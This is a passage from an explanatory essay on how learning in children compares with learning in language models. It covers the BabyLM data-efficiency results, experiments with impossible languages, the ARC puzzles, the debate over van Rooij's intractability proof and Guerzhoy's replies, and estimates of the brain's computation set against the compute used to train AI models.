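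The models did far worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. A model with the GPT-2 design scored 65% on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, even with 50 million words. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children also failed to learn the correct rule for questions. ChatGPT's success with the accordion therefore seems to depend on much more text.

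Small models also can't pick up a task from examples in the input, as Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 could. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that the ability doesn't develop reliably on this much data. They cite research finding that the parts of a network this ability relies on form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times Frank's figure for a well-read 20-year-old.

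Even these results make the models look somewhat more data-efficient than they are. The model that scored 86% processed its text several times, and a third of that text was educational material that a larger AI model had written. However, the kind of text mattered less than one might expect. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children learn differently from the models, perhaps because children respond to things that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

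They conclude that BabyLM has shown neither that a learner without inborn grammar can manage on a child's data nor that it can't. The second point matters because the models are still improving without help from linguists. In the 2025 contest, GPT-BERT averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests, against 55.4 for GPT-2 trained on the same text. GPT-BERT has no built-in grammar and learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the words on either side.

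### Languages that people could not learn

If people are born with a preference for certain grammars, there should be languages that no child could learn. Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" because they learn both kinds of language equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by altering the BabyLM text and training a new GPT-2 network on each version. Some versions shuffled the words, and others reversed part of each sentence or moved the marker for a verb's number and tense to four words after the verb. No known human language places such markers by counting words.

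Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Ordinary English always gave the lowest perplexity, though the differences were small for reversal and for the displaced markers. They suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which related words stand close together. People may share this bias because they also process sentences as they arrive. If so, predicting words in order would explain part of the human inductive bias without a special inborn grammar.

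Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite lesson from the same results. The languages that GPT-2 struggled to learn were random, or used a different arbitrary word order for each sentence length, which would be hard for any learner. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, though people supposedly cannot learn them. In their view, models learn too much too easily and need too much data because they lack the inborn biases that humans have.

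A wider test supports them. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily.

In November 2026, Jia and colleagues found that larger models learn such languages even better. They reported how much each change raised perplexity relative to an unaltered control.

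| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Arbitrary order fixed by sentence length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| Every other token first, then the rest | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| End of the sentence reversed | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 2% | 1% |

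Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to model size, and argue that large models rely more on meaning and less on word order. But the Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were given the altered English. For the late verb marker, the smallest Qwen model already shows almost all of the improvement, and a model 28 times larger adds only one percentage point, so previous experience is a likelier cause than size. The task also differs from a child's, because a model already trained on English only has to learn how the text was altered, much as an adult reader could learn to read backwards.

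None of these experiments tested children, and linguists do not agree on which languages are impossible. Together, the experiments suggest that language models have a weak preference for natural word order and that their inductive bias is looser than the one Chomsky attributes to people. This fits his view that people start with more structure, but it does not show that the structure is specific to language.

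### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. On this definition, a child who learns a game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that plays equally well after a million games.

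Chollet designed a test called ARC to measure this. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a typical puzzle, the first grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids might show only the closed outlines filled with yellow. The solver must then draw the result for a new grid. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

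The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also records what each attempt costs. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on the original version in December 2024, at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on it in February 2026, at about $7 a puzzle. The same model scored about 85%, at about $14 a puzzle, on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 on which people average 60%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% at launch. Much stronger models have come out since.

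These scores show that a trained model can now learn an unfamiliar rule from three examples, an ability few researchers expected GPT-3's successors to have so soon. By Chollet's definition, however, the model's experience also includes the trillions of tokens it was trained on and any practice on similar puzzles. People's experience likewise includes the years they spent handling objects before taking the test.

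### Why people need less

Evolution is an obvious candidate for explaining how children learn from limited experience. Frank describes theories on which infants start with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brain connections that help them acquire it quickly. Evolution would then have done some of the training before birth. It need not have shaped knowledge of grammar directly. Piantadosi points out that languages change as each generation learns them from the last, so even weak preferences in learners can produce stable patterns. Children might guess grammar correctly because earlier children shaped it to fit preferences they share.

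Brain size probably explains less of the gap in data, although the brain has far more connections than GPT-3 has parameters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, a larger network can reach the same loss with less text, but only up to a point. With the constants they fitted, even an infinitely large network would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion. That reduces the data needed by a factor of about four, while the gap is a factor of tens of thousands. However, the formula describes transformers trained in the usual way, and a brain may not follow it.

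A better learning method could save much more data. By the universal compression theory's estimate, if error fell modestly more steeply with data, reaching human-level language would take one ten-thousandth as much text. It is unclear whether the brain has such a method. Gwern notes that scientists have proposed many learning rules that neurons could follow, but none has beaten backpropagation, the calculus-based method that trains neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 has "a much better learning algorithm than us", because it stores so much in so few connections.

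Gwern thinks that none of the usual explanations is satisfactory, and lists other differences that a good one should also cover:

- Networks need huge amounts of text, yet they seem to learn about as well as people or animals in narrow comparisons, such as one between a transformer and chicks raised in virtual reality.
- If each of the brain's connections is worth thousands of parameters, as some neuroscience suggests, GPT-3 has less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. Yet it seems to know a much larger share than that of what a person knows.
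- Some people lose large parts of the brain early in life and still develop normal intelligence.
- Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next word better than people do, and is much worse at almost everything else.
- Tiny changes to an image still fool networks, and seldom fool people.

His own proposal is that the brain is far larger than its data would seem to require, and learns in very large steps from a small and varied set of experiences. Engineers, by contrast, usually train networks in small, careful steps on enormous datasets. A learner of the kind he describes would memorise little and perform badly for years, then settle on a solution that generalises well. This might also explain why adults remember almost nothing of early childhood. He rates the idea as "unlikely", and suggests testing it by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

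We can't infer how complicated the missing ingredient is from the size of the data gap. Wolfram's small network needed about 10 million examples to learn a rule about brackets that can be stated in one sentence. If people are born with preferences that are just as simple to describe, they could need far less experience to learn.

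## Cost of learning: the argument that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

A short program can take too much computation to find, just as the key to a good cipher does. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists argued that any machine learning human behaviour from examples faces this kind of problem. If they are right, engineers cannot reach human-like behaviour by scaling, and today's models resemble people only on the surface.

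### Tractable problems and finite brains

Comparing each of n objects with every other takes about n² steps, while checking every possible group of them takes 2ⁿ. With ten objects, that is about 100 steps compared with 1,000. With 100 objects, it is about 10,000 compared with 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to check all the groups. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

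Many problems seem intractable, including subset sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a target). Subset sum is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Brains have limited time and neurons, so some researchers conclude that people can have only the mental abilities that limited resources can support. Iris van Rooij, in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, argues that this helps psychologists by narrowing down the possible theories of the mind. For example, one theory holds that people understand an analogy by finding the best match between the parts of two things, such as an atom and the solar system. If some parts may go unmatched, two things with six parts each can be matched in 13,327 ways. With 18 parts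 each, the number rises to about 3 × 10¹⁸, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. People can't be trying them all, so the theory must either include a faster way to find a match or be revised.

Van Rooij also thinks the usual definition of tractable may be too strict for psychology. In her dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, she proposed including problems where the number of steps grows very rapidly only with some feature that stays small. For example, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs at most about a million when n = 1,000 and k is no more than 10.

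These limits apply to the computation needed to run a mind. Learning to imitate one, the subject of the 2024 argument, could take far more.

### The proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. Situations and behaviours are both strings of bits, and a situation is at most n bits long. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that does the job must exist. They also grant that this program can run quickly.

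Ingenia has to find a program no longer than a set limit, K, that satisfies

chance that the program's behaviour is human-like ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random choice. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If people might show four of 1,024 possible behaviours in any given situation, random choice succeeds 0.39% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program has to succeed only 0.40% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its success rate doesn't shrink too fast either.

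To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made of a string of n bits and one further bit. Either a fast program within the size limit predicts the further bit every time, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true by sampling from the source. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, despite the wide gap between them, by a theorem in Hirahara's (2022) *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

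The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source. Treat the string as the situation and the further bit as the behaviour, so that random choice succeeds half the time.
3. Run the method many times and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the source is predictable, at least one program will almost certainly beat 50% by a clear margin. If it is unpredictable, none can.
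5. The best program's score therefore solves the puzzle, and the whole procedure is fast.
6. But the puzzle is NP-hard, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist unless every NP-hard problem has one.

The repetition in step 3 makes up for an unreliable method. If it works on only one run in 100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole ability such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys", which impress people in casual use but fail rigorous tests. They think a psychologist who studies a decoy as if it were a mind will get a distorted and impoverished picture of people. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computer, but reject "makeism", the idea that building a mind would be enough to explain it.

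If the theorem applied to people, it would undermine step 1 of the argument for simplicity, because the machines would not really be doing what people do. It would not show that the human mind is complicated. When a Perfect-vs-Chance source is predictable, the program that predicts it is short and fast, and only finding it is hard.

### Hard puzzles with easy special cases

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points to a gap between the task and the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the samples as examples of human behaviour, but in step 2 the samples come from an arbitrary source, and the full proof assumes a method that works "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns well from human examples need not work on every source. The theorem rules out a fast method that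 can learn every rule a short, fast program could follow. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily followed rules are infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the argument by applying it to image classification. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, the same steps "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, the dataset on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. They would even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

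He compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general kind are hard. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list under these conditions:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ann won't come without Cat.
- Ben won't come without Cat.
- Cat won't come without Dan.

If Cat stays away, so do Ann and Ben, which breaks the first condition. So Cat must come, Dan must come too, and either Ann or Ben completes the list. Each condition involves only two people, so if one of them doesn't satisfy it, the other must. Fifty guests allow about 10¹⁵ possible lists, but the host can find one that works, or show that none does, by trying at most 100 starting guesses and following the consequences of each.

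Conditions that involve three people remove this shortcut. If at least one of Ann, Ben and Eve must come and Ann stays away, the host still doesn't know which of the other two to invite, and the number of combinations to try grows. Puzzles of this kind are NP-hard in general, but that is no evidence that a particular guest list is hard. Similarly, that some sources are infeasible to learn is no evidence that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

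The low bar for success also counts against applying the theorem to people. Suppose a shrug is an acceptable response in 5% of situations. A program that always shrugs is then human-like 5% of the time, far above the 0.40% that Ingenia needs with 1,024 possible behaviours. This program has learned almost nothing, so beating chance on real human behaviour is easy. It is hard only for sources in which no response is acceptable more often than another.

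Hirahara's theorem applies here only if Ingenia's program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. He notes that in his hard cases, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule that predicts the source. The rule checks whether the number of ones among certain bits of the string is odd or even, so writing it down takes roughly one bit for each bit of the string. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. Language models are far larger than their inputs. Even at one byte each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 175 gigabytes, and the longest input it accepts is about eight kilobytes.

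### What a repaired proof would need

A mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", and Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues don't have one. They require only that a computer could generate the samples of behaviour quickly. This allows sources that behave like no person, such as one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly; someone playing chess, for instance, makes legal moves.

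A defender might reply that people can follow any procedure, including one that encrypts messages, so human behaviour must include some cases that are infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper to do this. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become easy. If they leave out the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the messages, but this failure is hardly interesting, because a close friend couldn't predict them either and we wouldn't conclude that the friend doesn't behave like a person.

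A proof that human behaviour is infeasible to learn would also have to show that no inductive bias makes it feasible, including any that people are born with. Across all possible sources, no learner does better than any other on average, because a bias that helps with one source hurts with another. But the right bias can make a particular source easy to learn. Convolution, for example, helps image networks partly because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

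Learning theory is poorly equipped to prove that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that its standard model is worst-case in two ways, because the learner must cope with every rule in a class and every possible distribution of examples. Real learning problems involve typical cases, and Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that it has been difficult to prove these problems hard from worst-case assumptions. Hirahara adds that, if a widely held conjecture is true, one common type of proof can't show that learning is NP-hard when the learner's program may be of any practical length. Researchers can prove that learning is hard by assuming that good ciphers exist, but the sources that are hard to learn in those proofs behave like ciphers.

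Blanc and colleagues study whether a fast learning algorithm may need more examples than a slow one, a question closer to the data gap between children and language models. They derive such trade-offs from NP-hardness. Networks might need so much text partly because learning from less would take too much computation, though nobody has shown this for language.

### Answers since 2024

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim that machine learning can't reach human-level cognition, and wrote that the sun would die out first. They treat the 2024 theorem as settled and don't address the objection about arbitrary sources. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that technology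 companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend on training.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a further difficulty. Physical processes on Earth produced people. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either NP-hard problems can be solved quickly or people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the usual assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly than to believe in the accident.

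Evolution could have produced people even if the learning problem is intractable. Intractability describes how the computation needed for the worst cases grows, and the evolution of people is a single case that may have been much easier. Evolution also didn't have to match a set of examples. It only had to produce creatures that survived.

The fact that people evolved does not show that producing human-like behaviour took little computation. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine theories in which evolution makes thinking tractable, for instance by giving people a toolbox of simple rules. They argue that such theories only move the difficulty to evolution, which has to find the right toolbox.

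### What trained models have learned

Without the theorem, we need experiments to tell whether today's systems are decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", but this is a weaker claim than it sounds. About 10³⁰ different situations can be described in 100 bits, so a program that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸. The error rate in situations people actually meet matters more, and only tests can measure it.

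The tests so far show that some human behaviour is learnable. GPT-3 learned to continue human text far better than chance at a cost one company could afford, and Centaur predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments. The computation used to train each model is an upper bound on the computation needed to learn what it can do.

Part of the decoy charge doesn't depend on the theorem. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest point out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. A model could likewise predict what people do without working the way their minds do. This is a good reason not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on how much human behaviour a machine can learn.

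Neural networks have learned to imitate human text and choices in laboratory experiments, but a great deal of human behaviour remains untested. Much of human life, such as bringing up a child or keeping a friendship going for decades, leaves few records that a machine could learn from. Learning to imitate it might take little computation or a great deal, and the models trained so far don't give an upper bound.

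## Operations: how much computing the brain does

Engineers can count the operations that go into training or running a neural network, but nobody can do this for a brain, because neurons do not work through a list of additions and multiplications. Researchers therefore ask how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, given the right program.

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain. An operation is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

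Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in the only bridge that already crosses the river. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Synapses, retinas and watts

The method he trusts most starts from the brain's signals. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, multiplies three quantities:

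synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

The low estimate is 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 operation per spike, or 10¹³ operations a second. The high estimate is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100, or 10¹⁷. The brain also needs computation to determine when each of its 10¹¹ neurons fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million operations a second per neuron for this, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little.

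A second method estimates the computing needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales that up to the whole. Moravec (1998) used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

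However, the retina does more than this, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks trained to predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

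Carlsmith tried the same approach with vision in the cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10⁹ operations. At ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, that is 10¹⁰ operations a second. If fully matching human performance would take 100 times as many, and the brain devotes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its capacity to the task, the whole brain would perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this estimate "very made-up".

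The third method sets an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. With the same power, an ideal computer could do about 10²¹ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ if it used the multiplier circuits in current chips. But these operation counts are limits on chip-like arithmetic, and the brain need not work that way. In theory, a very long computation can erase few bits.

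| Method | Operations a second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synapses and firing rates | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Recognising pictures in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit for chip-like arithmetic | At most 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ |

Most of the disagreement is about which biological details a computer can leave out. If a synapse only adds its weight to a total, one operation per spike is enough. If its precise timing and its neighbours also matter, each spike may take hundreds of operations or more. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this by experiment because they can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving.

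### A lifetime and a training run

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, including during sleep. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about a third as many.

Epoch's figure is about six times what Wolfram's rule of one step per weight per token gives for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Epoch counts the multiplication and the addition at each weight separately, and training has to work backwards through the network as well as forwards, which roughly triples the work. That makes about six operations per weight per token, and 6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens is 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

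The highest estimate for any model in Epoch's figures, which Our World in Data published on 2 December 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How this compares with a human lifetime depends heavily on the estimate used for the brain.

| Model | Training operations | Lifetimes if the brain does 10¹³ a second | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
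| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 94,000 | 940 | 9 |

The model figures are uncertain too. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch's error margins, which range from a factor of three for estimates based on good technical details to a factor of 31 for speculative ones. Even if the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, its training would still have used as much computing as a brain does in 30 lifetimes, at the central estimate for the brain. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so Astra may not be the largest.

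If the central estimate is about right, today's training method needs far more computing than a person uses growing up. GPT-3 was trained with a third of a lifetime's computing and was much less capable than a 30-year-old. The models that outperform most people at well-defined intellectual tasks were trained with hundreds of lifetimes' worth. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the gap nearly disappears. If the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, one lifetime uses a thousand times as much computing as Astra's training did.

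The sum also leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain before a person's life began. But no person learns as much as a model does from its training text. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does far more computing per word than a network and sees far fewer words. By the age of 20 it has done about 6 × 10²³ operations, and a keen reader has taken in about 400 million words, which works out to roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. GPT-3's training used about 10¹² per token. Much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving, so this ratio doesn't measure how much computing it devotes to each word, but the gap is large enough that extra computing could still help people learn more from less text.

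### Running a trained model

Using a trained network takes much less computing than training it. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) counts about two operations per token for every parameter in use. On cautious assumptions, a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, roughly a page of text, takes 10¹⁴ operations. At the central estimate, the brain performs that many in a tenth of a second, far less time than a person needs to write a page.

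Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It assumes people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. At that pace GPT-5 would need 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

A token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a moment of human thought, so whole tasks are a fairer comparison. On programming tasks that take people about an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, or 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, which is 6 to 360 times as many as the model used.

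For the tasks that models can do, scaling has shown that using the ability takes modest computing, probably less than a brain has available. Acquiring the ability by today's methods takes a great deal of computing.

Computers are limited by memory as well as by operations per second. An H100, a common AI chip, can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain. When running a language model, it may reach only about a tenth of that, mainly because it can't fetch the weights from memory fast enough. Memory also limits brain simulations. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, so he regenerated its anatomy at every time step instead.

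### How complicated is one neuron?

The highest estimates rest on the idea that a single neuron does far more than a unit in a neural network, which just adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function. The best-known evidence comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, 2021). The study gave many patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the simulation well.

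They also found that the main cause was the NMDA receptors at some synapses. These receptors let current through only if the surrounding membrane is already partly activated, so neighbouring synapses reinforce one another. When the team removed the receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith notes that a 2020 preprint of this work could imply about 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain. That is about 10¹⁰ for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, or 10,000 times the most he had allowed.

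In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues then imitated the same simulated neuron with fewer than ten thousand parameters, compared with millions in Beniaguev's networks. The earlier networks had no memory, so every millisecond they had to recompute the neuron's state from a long stretch of recent input. Spieler's model keeps internal values that fade slowly, much as the charge in a real neuron does. If it uses each parameter once a millisecond, at two operations each, it needs at most about 2 × 10⁷ operations a second. A brain of such neurons would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 500 times less than the earlier estimate but still above Carlsmith's range.

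The neuron was the same in both studies, so the first network was large mostly because its design suited the neuron poorly. The size of a network that imitates a neuron is an upper bound on the size needed, and a better design can lower that bound by a factor of hundreds. The result about NMDA receptors is more reliable because the design stayed the same and the neuron changed. It is good evidence that these receptors make a neuron's behaviour more complicated.

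Both studies imitated a simulated neuron, but researchers have also found computation in real dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Spencer Smith and colleagues (2013) recorded local spikes in the dendrites of neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the animals looked at moving patterns. When the researchers suppressed these spikes, the neurons responded less selectively to the pattern's orientation.

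Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) studied slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Some dendrites produced an unusual kind of spike that was strongest when the input just passed the threshold and weakened as the input grew. In a computer model, this let one dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

A standard unit with a threshold cannot respond to each of two inputs alone but stay silent when they arrive together. If it stays silent without input, its threshold is zero or more. Each input must exceed the threshold alone, so their sum exceeds it by even more, and the unit responds. The usual solution is a small network with an extra layer. A neuron that can do this is therefore equivalent to several units, perhaps many, but the experiments don't show how much of this ability a brain needs for any particular task.

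### Simulating a fly from its wiring diagram

If the details of each neuron mattered a great deal, a simulation that left them out should fail. The fruit fly is a good test case because researchers have mapped the connections of its whole adult brain.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons and 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule. It added up its incoming signals, let the total leak away over time, and fired when the total reached a threshold. The wiring map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and each neuron's predicted chemical type determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to.

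When the team switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthpart to feed. Experiments with living flies confirmed many of the predictions. The team also used the model to trace a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

The model's neurons were silent unless something stimulated them, whereas many real ones are active all the time. It left out electrical connections between neurons and the chemical messengers that act beyond a single synapse. Nothing in it could change with hunger or experience, so it could not show why hungry and full flies respond differently to the same drop of sugar.

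Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's visual system as a network based on its wiring diagram. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are. The team estimated these values by training the network to detect motion in video. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies.

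These simulations are evidence that a simple model of a neuron is enough for some purposes, at least in flies and in short pathways from sensing to action. They support the low end of the range of operations per neuron better than the 10¹⁰ implied by Beniaguev's networks. Larger neurons with more elaborate dendrites, like those in the human cortex, could need more operations to simulate.

### Hinton's comparison

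In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton suggested that GPT-4 has a better learning algorithm than people do. He said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. On that view, the brain's size is weak evidence of how large a system must be to hold a given amount of knowledge.

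A parameter is one fixed number, while a synapse can strengthen or weaken over milliseconds, hours or years, and its effect depends on where it sits on the dendrite. As Gwern's comparison with GPT-3 suggests, this objection to equating the two makes Hinton's puzzle harder, because the brain would then have even more capacity.

Other objections do weaken his argument. Much of the brain is used for seeing, balancing, recognising faces and moving the hands, and a quiz of facts doesn't test what the brain has stored for those tasks. People also can't remember what they have never come across. GPT-4 has seen far more text than anyone could read, so some of its advantage in knowledge comes from exposure rather than from the way it learns.

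People may retain more information than neural networks do from each word they read. Landauer's estimate that people retain two bits a second works out to about half a bit per word at a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per training token. Both figures are rough, and networks still appear to store more per connection.

Brains and artificial neural networks may each be sparing with whatever they are short of. In 2014 Hinton pointed out that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which is about 100,000 synapses for every second of life. GPT-3 had more training tokens than weights, so it had to store what it learned compactly, which a brain doesn't need to do.

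## Whether the complexity lies in the mind or in its surroundings

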